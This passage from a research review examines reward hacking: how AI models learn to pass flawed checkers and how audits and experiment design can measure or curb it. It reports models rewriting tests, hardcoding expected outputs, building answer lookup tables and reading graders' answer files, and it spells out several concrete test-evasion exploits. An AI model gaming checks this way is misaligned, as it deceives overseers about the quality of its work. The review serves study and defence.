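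In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting model matters. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit two program files, one for its solution and one containing the test. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always report success. A separate check of the arithmetic, which training never used, identified the hacks.

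Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to hack and the other six improved at the puzzle. One of the two that learned to hack, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, ended at about 60%.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data, but this also keeps every wrong solution that passes.

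Hacking was still near zero when reinforcement learning began. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which had not hacked without the fine-tuning, then reached a hacking rate of 96%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the run, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

The type of hack also matched the examples. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test, while the 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack without examples always changed the target.

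In the three-answer example, an error this rare would not displace correct answers unless they were rarer still. A likely reason it did so here is that the model uses the same parameters for every puzzle. The same edit to the test file passes every puzzle, so each time the model tries it on one puzzle, the edit becomes more likely on all the others, whereas each correct solution is a different formula. Some of the models stopped producing correct solutions that they had produced earlier.

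The objection still has some support. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters never learned to hack, even after the fine-tuning, and two smaller models kept a hacking rate below 20%. In a separate comparison, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Small models generally hacked later when the data contained fewer hacks. One of them reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three shares, only at different speeds. Another levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the other two.

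The cheating also carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few of the tests for programming problems from HumanEval, then used another language model to judge which of the programs that passed those tests had cheated. For Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, the cheating rate rose from 4% to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the puzzles. The models now cheated by writing the expected outputs into their programs instead of changing the tests. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

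Starting with a model that rarely tries to exploit checker errors therefore gives some protection. However, two of the eight found an error unaided, and a few hundred bad examples in earlier training can remove the protection without a visible change in the initial hacking rate.

### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

Designers who can't rule out accepted errors in advance can't detect them from the training record either. Moya and colleagues' proof shows why a complete record of the prompts, answers, verdicts and parameter updates looks the same with or without such errors.

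Two designers use the order-only checker for lists. One wants the input list sorted, and the other will accept any list in increasing order, including an empty one. If both start from the same model and use the same random choices, the model's answers, the checker's verdicts and the updates are the same at every step, so the two training records are identical. An alarm computed from the record therefore goes off in both runs or in neither, and it is wrong in one of them, because only the first designer's run contains accepted errors.

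Knowing that some accepted answers are errors does not help to find them. Any division of the accepted answers into correct ones and errors produces the same pass/fail record as the opposite division, which swaps the two groups. A rule that labels an accepted answer correctly under one division therefore mislabels it under the other. Choosing labels at random has the same problem, because the chances of mislabeling the answer under the two divisions add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

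The same swap shows that no remedy is guaranteed to work. If an adjustment makes errors rarer without making correct answers rarer, then under the swapped division it makes correct answers rarer without making errors rarer, and nothing in the record shows which division holds. This applies to the KL penalties discussed earlier, which depend only on the model and its starting point. A KL penalty limits how far the error rate can move, but not in which direction.

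These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible definition of correctness. Someone who knows something about the task can do better. For example, the truncation method described earlier assumes that errors need less reasoning than correct answers, and it works to the extent that this is true.

### Auditing some of the accepted answers

An audit supplies the true label of an accepted answer, which the record lacks. The simplest way to use these labels is to subtract, from each training step, λ times the direction that raises the probability of answers the audit found wrong. But because answers share parameters, this can also lower the probability of correct answers.

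Moya and colleagues' remedy, projected audit correction, first removes from that direction any part that would change acceptance. At that moment, acceptance then grows as fast as it would have without the correction, so any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers. If the audits cover every error the model gives, errors become rarer whenever

λ × |projected error direction|² > growth of p_H under ordinary training

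In the three-answer example with 10% correct and 15% error, a λ above about 0.32 makes the error's share of accepted answers fall at the start of training. Because acceptance as a whole is rising, the error itself becomes less common only if λ is above about 4.8. These directions change during training, so the designer has to keep the correction strong enough throughout.

In the digit-replacement task, auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness to 97.2%, compared with 2.2% without audits. Auditing a random quarter of them, about 72 answers per run, gave 95.2%. The projection mattered less than the audits. Simple subtraction in place of the projection ended at 98.4%, though it reached high correctness more slowly, and acceptance dipped below its starting value early in four of five runs.

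Random selection helped here because every accepted answer had a chance of being audited. In the experiments with shared weights, Moya and colleagues chose which answers to audit in advance. When they audited only a small part of the errors, errors were still common at the end of training.

### Spending a small audit budget

Audits usually take more resources than automatic checks, so a designer can audit only some answers. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied which answers to audit and what reward to give when an audit finds an error.

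Their argument starts from how GRPO sets the push on an answer, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If k answers in a group of K pass and all the others get the same lower reward, each passing answer gets a push of

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K k)]

With K = 16, this is 3.75 when one answer passes, 0.97 when eight do and 0.25 when fifteen do. A wrong answer that passes unnoticed therefore gains most when few other answers in its group pass. Li and colleagues audit whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out.

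The reward for a caught error matters as much. In Li and colleagues' programming task, passing earned 3.5 and a well-formed failure 0.5. If every passing answer in a group is an error and each gets 0.5 after the audit, all the rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. Li and colleagues instead give a caught error −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it, which exactly reverses the effect the group would have had without the audit.

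They tested this by training Qwen3, a 4-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode programming problems for 40 steps, starting from a point where 24% of its answers were already hacks. Auditing up to one third of the passing answers, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes, brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order with the same penalty left hacking at 36% to 52%, compared with 53% without audits, and used about twice as many labels. When caught errors received a reward of 0.5 instead of −2.5, choosing the groups with the fewest passes did no better than choosing at random.

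One order of auditing left fewer undetected errors than the other on this task, but program correctness at the end of training did not differ detectably between the two.

Random audits probably failed for Li and colleagues, but worked for Moya and colleagues with a random quarter, because the two groups weighted caught errors differently. Moya and colleagues divide each caught error's contribution by its chance of being audited, so on average the correction is as strong as if they had audited everything. Li and colleagues' plain random audits do not do this, and the errors they miss outweigh those they catch. When they did reweight random audits, hacking also fell to low levels. In the Countdown-Code puzzles, though, the two reweighted methods they tried scored 6 to 12 points lower on new problems than auditing the groups with the fewest passes first. Auditing every passing answer came within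 about two points of that method, which used 28% as many labels. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the lower scores to the randomness of the reweighted corrections.

Auditing too few answers can also fail to stop hacking. On LeetCode, auditing 10% of passing answers left hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs, while 20% was enough in both. Li and colleagues could often predict whether an audit plan would work by adding up the push it would leave on errors at the start of training. The sign of that sum correctly predicted whether hacking would die out in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had fixed the prediction beforehand. The size of the sum was a poor guide, since one plan produced a more negative sum than their own method but worse training results.

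The runs were short and began after hacking had appeared, and the stronger check was assumed to be reliable. If that check, which is also fixed, accepts some wrong answers, training will favour the wrong answers that pass both checks.

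## Whether longer search and more capable models exploit checkers more

A designer can strengthen a search by running it longer or using a more capable model. The evidence on longer search is easier to interpret because an experiment can keep the model and the checker fixed, so any change comes from the extra steps. Two models usually differ in size, training data and the behaviour their developers have encouraged, so a difference in their results can have several causes.

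### Larger networks trained on flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether stronger agents do more damage when their reward is flawed. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy by reinforcement learning and scored the agents with a separate true reward.

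The researchers strengthened the agents in four ways. More training steps lengthened the search, finer control over actions enlarged the set of candidate solutions, and larger neural networks or more accurate observations made the searcher more capable. Most of the results concern network size, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents grew stronger, and for four of those five it fell abruptly. In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey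 time because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector they tried did little better than guessing on at least one task.

Two of the five falls in true reward depend on how that reward weighs competing aims. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it also penalized the political damage of acting before many people were visibly ill. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and their true reward fell because it measured the cost of treatment. An emergency visit was priced at $1,350 and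 a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin saved money only if about 4,200 units or fewer prevented a visit. A doctor might well prefer the larger networks' treatment despite its higher cost.

Some flawed proxies did no harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Longer training and larger networks can also have different effects under the same proxy. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. With this proxy, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did after an initial rise.

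The proxy and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even when optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents at the start of training, so a designer who measured it early would have been too optimistic.

The researchers deliberately chose flawed proxies, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real checkers fail. Their agents also learned each task from scratch, with no information about what people wanted beyond the reward. A larger language model usually understands its instructions better, which could make it less likely to settle for a solution its designer would reject.

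### Visible and hidden tests for whole programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written specification and visible tests it could run as it worked. A hidden set of tests graded the result.

The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests for every task. Zhao and colleagues measure the "reward hacking gap", the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones.

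Most agents came close to passing all the visible tests, so differences in the gap mostly reflect failures on the hidden tests. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The trend predicts a rise of about 26 points from the average short task (5,100 lines) to the average long one (45,600 lines). The worst gaps differed much more, at 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

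The tests also covered less of each program's behaviour as the programs grew. The average long task has nine times as much code as the average short task, but almost the same number of visible tests (54 versus 53). Larger programs have many more ways for features to interact (10 features form 45 pairs, and 40 features form 780), so a similar number of tests covers a much smaller part of the behaviour. The trend with size therefore reflects weaker checking as well as longer work, and might be smaller if the number of tests grew with the program.

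Adding tests of combined features to the visible set did not always help. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on a C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. These single-task results are noisy. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one counts for 9 points.

### Incompetence or exploitation

The gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't distinguish an agent that exploited the visible tests from one that couldn't write a better program. On the database task, agents often wrote a separate handler for each feature, and the handlers could not pass information to one another. One such program passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, and deliberate exploits were rare in the selection of programs they inspected. Most failures came from features that did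 not work together or from unhandled edge cases.

The visible tests accept all of these programs despite their errors, so the gap is a reasonable measure of how much a checker overstates quality. But an agent that writes a mediocre program in good faith can have the same gap as one that cheats, which makes the gap a poor measure of how often agents look for loopholes.

A compiler built by another team shows that a large gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't always indicate exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passes a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. On this benchmark's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of visible tests and 83.3% of hidden ones. Nearly all of that 14.5-point gap came from 61 hidden tests that contain invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. The suite its builders used had only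 valid programs, so they had no sign of the problem. The gap reveals a real omission in that suite, but it doesn't seem to be reward hacking.

Zhao and colleagues all work at Weco AI, and three of the four co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, one of the three search methods they tested. Their results do not consistently favour AIDE. It gave the best hidden scores with OpenAI's Codex agent but the largest gap with OpenCode, an open-source agent. With Anthropic's Claude Code, all three methods left gaps of 43 to 48 points.

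### More steps with the same model

The search methods differ in how they use extra steps. AIDE keeps a tree of programs and usually improves the one with the highest visible score. The "linear" method and Autoresearch both revise one program repeatedly, but the linear method returns the last version, while Autoresearch returns the version with the highest visible score.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the typical gap never reached zero, however many steps the agent took. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but theirs grew late in the search. The 90th-percentile gap stayed high and often rose. The typical gap changed less over the search with Autoresearch.

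One search on the compiler task shows how extra steps can make the result worse. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of visible tests and 43% of hidden ones. Later in the same search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of visible tests and no hidden ones. AIDE selects by visible score, so it returned the lookup program, whereas stopping earlier would have left the designer with a partly working compiler.

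A program can improve even as the gap between its visible and hidden scores widens. Suppose extra steps raise the visible score from 50% to 90% and the hidden score from 40% to 60%. The gap triples from 10 to 30 points, but the program is better. The researchers track the gap at each step, which supports the claim that longer search makes the visible score more misleading. They would also need the hidden score at each step to tell whether longer search leaves the designer worse off.

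Their earlier study, included as an appendix, used 43 tasks in which an agent speeds up a kernel, a small piece of graphics-chip code. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training job that used it. The researchers labelled a result as hacking if the kernel ran faster alone but the full job did not. The share of tasks with this outcome rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

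That label includes some harmless results. If a kernel takes up 1% of a job, doubling its speed saves only 0.5% of the total time, which could easily be lost in measurement noise. Extra steps also give the agent more chances to find any improvement. The rise supports the claim that longer search produces more accepted errors, but the error share also depends on how many genuine improvements the agent found at each stage.

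In the same study, having the model review its own search history for signs of hacking was an unreliable remedy. On the kernel tasks, two ways of triggering the review lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60%, and two others had no benefit. On ten algorithm-design problems, one of the triggers that had worked on the kernel tasks raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Reinforcement learning gives clearer evidence that more steps can do harm, because researchers can track true performance throughout. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against a test program with three known loopholes. A solution could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by exiting before the tests could fail, or by adding a file that changes how the tests run. The researchers measured the true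 pass rate with a complete set of tests that was never used in training.

As training continued, the true pass rate rose to 49% at about step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. By the end, nearly 65% of solutions were hacks, meaning they scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and almost nothing on the complete ones.

Beigi and colleagues date sustained hacking from step 164, well after the true pass rate began to fall. Between those two points, the model produced more solutions that did well on the flawed tests but only partly solved the task. The model also became better at describing an exploit when asked before it used exploits often. Scores for this ability helped predict later hacking, even among versions of the model that rarely hacked at the time.

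When the researchers switched the training reward to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, a level that had taken 164 steps to reach in the original training. Training with the complete tests had stopped the model from using the exploits without removing what it had learned about them.

A language model can also learn an exploit during a long task, without any further training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a record of all the earlier games. The answer was in a file the models could find. When models cheated, they often started only after several games, and once they had opened the file they almost always did so again.

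Even a small chance of discovery adds up over repeated games. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding the file in each game and uses it from then on. A test with one game would measure a 10% cheating rate, but over ten games the model would cheat in 41% of them on average, and by the tenth its chance of cheating would be 65%. An evaluation with short tasks can therefore understate cheating in long ones, even if the model is no more inclined to cheat at the end than at the start.

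### Different results for more capable models

The studies disagree on whether better models exploit checkers more. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. All the models had almost the same visible scores, but the stronger ones passed more hidden tests. Even the strongest models still had a gap. Because incompetence causes much of the gap, this trend mostly shows that better models write better programs.

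Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) looked for exploits more directly in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with the visible tests and the script that runs them. An agent could cheat by copying expected outputs into its solution or editing the tests. The researchers detected cheating with hidden tests, checks for changed files, a language model that read the solution, and human review of suspicious cases.

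Deliberate cheating was rare on the 145 problems with fair tests. Codex with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro each cheated once, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 cheated three times. In Gemini's case, it altered the test script but its solution was correct. Claude Code also gave shortcut solutions to 20.7% of the problems, for example by solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Some of these passed even the hidden tests.

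Gabor and colleagues ran all models in the same software setup and found that exploit rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable. Across all the developers' models, they found no significant trend over time. They warn that the set of problems is fixed, so later models may cheat less on them because they can solve more of them. Those models could still be cheating on harder problems.

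The nine remaining problems had unfair tests, which for instance accepted only one of several correct answers. GPT-5 copied expected outputs on four of them and Claude Sonnet 4 on three. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, changes tests so that they contradict the task description, so any solution that passes must be an exploit. Gabor and colleagues report that on ImpossibleBench's contest problems GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%, far less than on their own nine. They suggest that models copy an expected answer more readily when it is correct, if arbitrary, than when it is plainly wrong.

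Because ImpossibleBench's tasks are impossible, its results aren't confounded by stronger models solving more tasks. But it measures what models do when the instructions and the tests conflict, and some of the "exploits" it counts are repairs to a wrong test. Gabor and colleagues consider such repairs arguably desirable, even though the instructions forbade them. A designer whose tests are merely incomplete would learn little from these rates.

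METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found higher rates of cheating on longer tasks. Gabor and colleagues report that METR counted cheating by GPT-5 in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) on software and research tasks, compared with one of 145 problems in their own tests. The difference could be chance, since a true rate of 2.3% on both sets would produce at most one case in 145 problems about 15% of the time. Roth and colleagues report that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, cheated in 30% of METR's runs on one set of research tasks. GPT-5's figure covers a different mix of tasks, so the two numbers do not measure the change between the models.

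### How training changes the rate

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as analysing log files or speeding up code, in an environment where shortcuts were available but unnecessary. Logs of each run showed whether a model had used a shortcut. In one run, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It found the answers in a folder that belonged to the grader and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight. The grader marked the copied answer correct, so o3 bypassed the intended method rather than getting a wrong answer accepted.

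| Model | Tasks completed | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of the tasks, but on the standard versions Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3 used one in about one run in eight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1-Zero also completed similar shares but differed in how often they used exploits. A model's ability to do the tasks is therefore, by itself, a poor predictor of how often it cheats on them.

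DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero make the closest comparison, because they share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was higher in all four types of task. Thaman calls this strong evidence that exploits are associated with reinforcement learning, but not a clean test of its effect, because the two models' entire later training differs.

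OpenAI's models follow a similar pattern. The rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and between 6.8% and 11.8% for OpenAI's reasoning models. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of zero on the standard tasks, and developers also use reinforcement learning to discourage exploits. What the training rewards probably matters more than whether it uses reinforcement learning, as the audit experiments in the previous section suggest.

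The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra checks but the same exploits. Honest solutions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, which fits the earlier argument that an exploit becomes more attractive when the honest solution takes more work. Two of those models had never cheated on the standard tasks, so a rate of zero on easy tasks does not guarantee zero on harder ones.

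Some of the smaller figures deserve little weight. Thaman reports an exploit rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one type of task, but with the sample sizes the paper describes, even a single exploit would give a higher rate. The difference between 0.6% and 13.9% is too large for such errors to matter much, but differences of a percentage point or two between models could easily be noise.

Closing the known loopholes reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed about as many tasks as before (82.8% compared with 83.2%). The measures included keeping the grader's files out of the agent's reach and checking that each required step had taken place. Most exploits in this setting therefore occurred on tasks that the models could have completed without them.

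### Exploits planted on purpose

Researchers who plant an exploit know that it exists and can detect its use automatically. Roth and colleagues did this with 21 text games. They gave each model a small file system containing one or more planted exploits, such as a file with the answer, a bug in the game's rules, or an opponent's private instructions, and a program flagged every use.

On average, twelve models used an exploit in 17.2% of three-game sequences. Averaged across the four kinds of exploit, rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also varied greatly by kind of exploit. GPT-5.4 never opened a file containing the answer but used a planted bug in 28% of sequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the answer file in 7.2% of sequences and used a bug in 8%, but read its opponent's instructions in 34.3%.

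Skill at the games did not predict cheating well. Calculated from the published table, the correlation between a model's average cheating rate and its win rate in games without cheating is about 0.3, and it falls below 0.1 when Gemma, the weakest player, is left out. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest link in either direction.

Difficulty had a clearer effect. Roth and colleagues made three of the games harder in five stages, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and the cheating rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. Telling models not to cheat lowered the rate for every model tested, but not to zero. Telling them they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less.

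A flagged action doesn't prove intent. A model may open a file out of curiosity or find a bug through an ordinary mistake, and a weaker model is more likely to do so. Roth and colleagues found reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules and then broke them, but that evidence doesn't show how many of the other cases were deliberate.

### Why the results can all be right

Three quantities help to reconcile these findings. Suppose a model first tries to solve a task honestly and looks for an exploit only if it fails. If s is its chance of solving the task, f the chance that it finds an exploit, and u the chance that it uses one it has found, it returns an exploit with probability

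(1 − s) × f × u

Greater capability raises s, which lowers the exploit rate, but also raises f, which increases it. Training changes u and may change the other two. In the following invented example, a stronger model finds exploits 80% of the time and a weaker one 30%. The stronger model solves the easy task 99% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time, while the weaker model solves them 90% and 2% of the time. Both use 20% of the exploits they find, except in the last row, where training has reduced this to 2%.

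| Model | Exploits, easy task | Exploits, hard task | Error share, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.6% | 5.9% | 75% |
| Stronger | 0.2% | 12.8% | 39% |
| Stronger, trained not to exploit | 0.02% | 1.3% | 6% |

The same gain in ability cuts the exploit rate by almost three quarters on the easy task but more than doubles it on the hard one. The error share on the hard task still falls, because the stronger model solves that task ten times as often. On hard tasks, greater capability therefore appears to worsen the problem when measured by the number of exploits, but to reduce it when measured by the error share.

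Gabor and colleagues found falling rates among Anthropic's models, which could come from a higher s on a fixed set of problems, a lower u, or both. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models, mainly because those models are more likely to solve the task. Thaman's two DeepSeek models are close in ability, so the large difference in their rates suggests a difference in inclination, although R1-Zero may also be better at finding exploits. In ImpossibleBench, s is zero for every model, so the rate depends only on f and u.

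The formula leaves out models that take a shortcut without trying the honest route, as o3 did with the log file. For these models, a higher s offers less protection. The formula also assumes that models know when they have failed, but the model presumably believes many of the wrong programs that checkers accept to be correct.

Longer search also raises both s and f, because additional steps can let an agent finish an honest solution or discover a loophole. Which effect is larger depends on the task. Results improved and then declined in both Cobbe and colleagues' work on school mathematics and Beigi and colleagues' training run. Helff and colleagues' puzzles separate the effect of length from that of capability fairly well. Giving GPT-5 mini more reasoning produced more shortcuts, while the more capable GPT-5 produced almost none.

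It is less clear whether language models begin to exploit checkers at a particular size. Beigi and colleagues say they began their work after observing that larger models trained on a proxy reward started to reason explicitly about how to satisfy it. But size alone does not determine whether a model exploits its checker. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, a smaller Qwen model learned to hack unaided and a larger one did not. Gao and colleagues' larger policy did not overoptimize any sooner than their smaller one. The abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues found came from small networks in simulations, so they do not establish a threshold for language models.

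### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The exploit rate on a fixed benchmark combines all three quantities. On Gabor and colleagues' fair problems, Codex solved 77.2% and Claude Code 42.1%, so Claude Code had far more failures that could have led it to cheat. A fairer test would give each model tasks that it solves at the same rate, such as half the time, when no exploit is available. Then 1 − s would be the same for both, and any difference in exploit rate would come from finding exploits or using them. Roth and colleagues' games would suit this test well because their difficulty is already adjustable.

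Researchers can separate finding an exploit from using it by making a known exploit more or less visible. In the easiest version of Roth and colleagues' file system, the instructions tell the model exactly where the answer file is, so f, the chance of finding it, is 100%, and the rate at which the model opens the file measures its inclination to use it. In harder versions the file is several folders deep among decoys, and in the hardest it is also encrypted. If a model opens the file 20% of the time when told the location and 5% of the time when it has to search, its chance of finding the file is roughly 25%. The model may take a mention of the file as permission to use it, so the instructions should also forbid its use in some runs.

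To isolate the effect of training, researchers need models from the same family that differ in only one part of their training. They could train copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, one with a flawed checker and one with a corrected checker, as Helff and colleagues did with puzzles about trains. Repeating this for several model sizes would show whether the effect of the flaw grows with capability. Successive versions from a single training run are less informative, because the model's ability and its inclination to exploit the checker change together.

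Experiments on longer search should start every run from the same point, keep the checker fixed, and report both the hidden score and its gap from the checker's score at each step. They should also record how many tasks the agent has actually solved and how many wrong solutions the checker has accepted.

Researchers need about 2,300 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between exploit rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Thaman puts the price of a run on a leading model at $5 to $50, so comparing two models would cost about $23,000 to $230,000. Making tasks harder or planting an exploit in plain sight raises the rates and lowers that cost, but it also makes the test less like the conditions in which people use the models.
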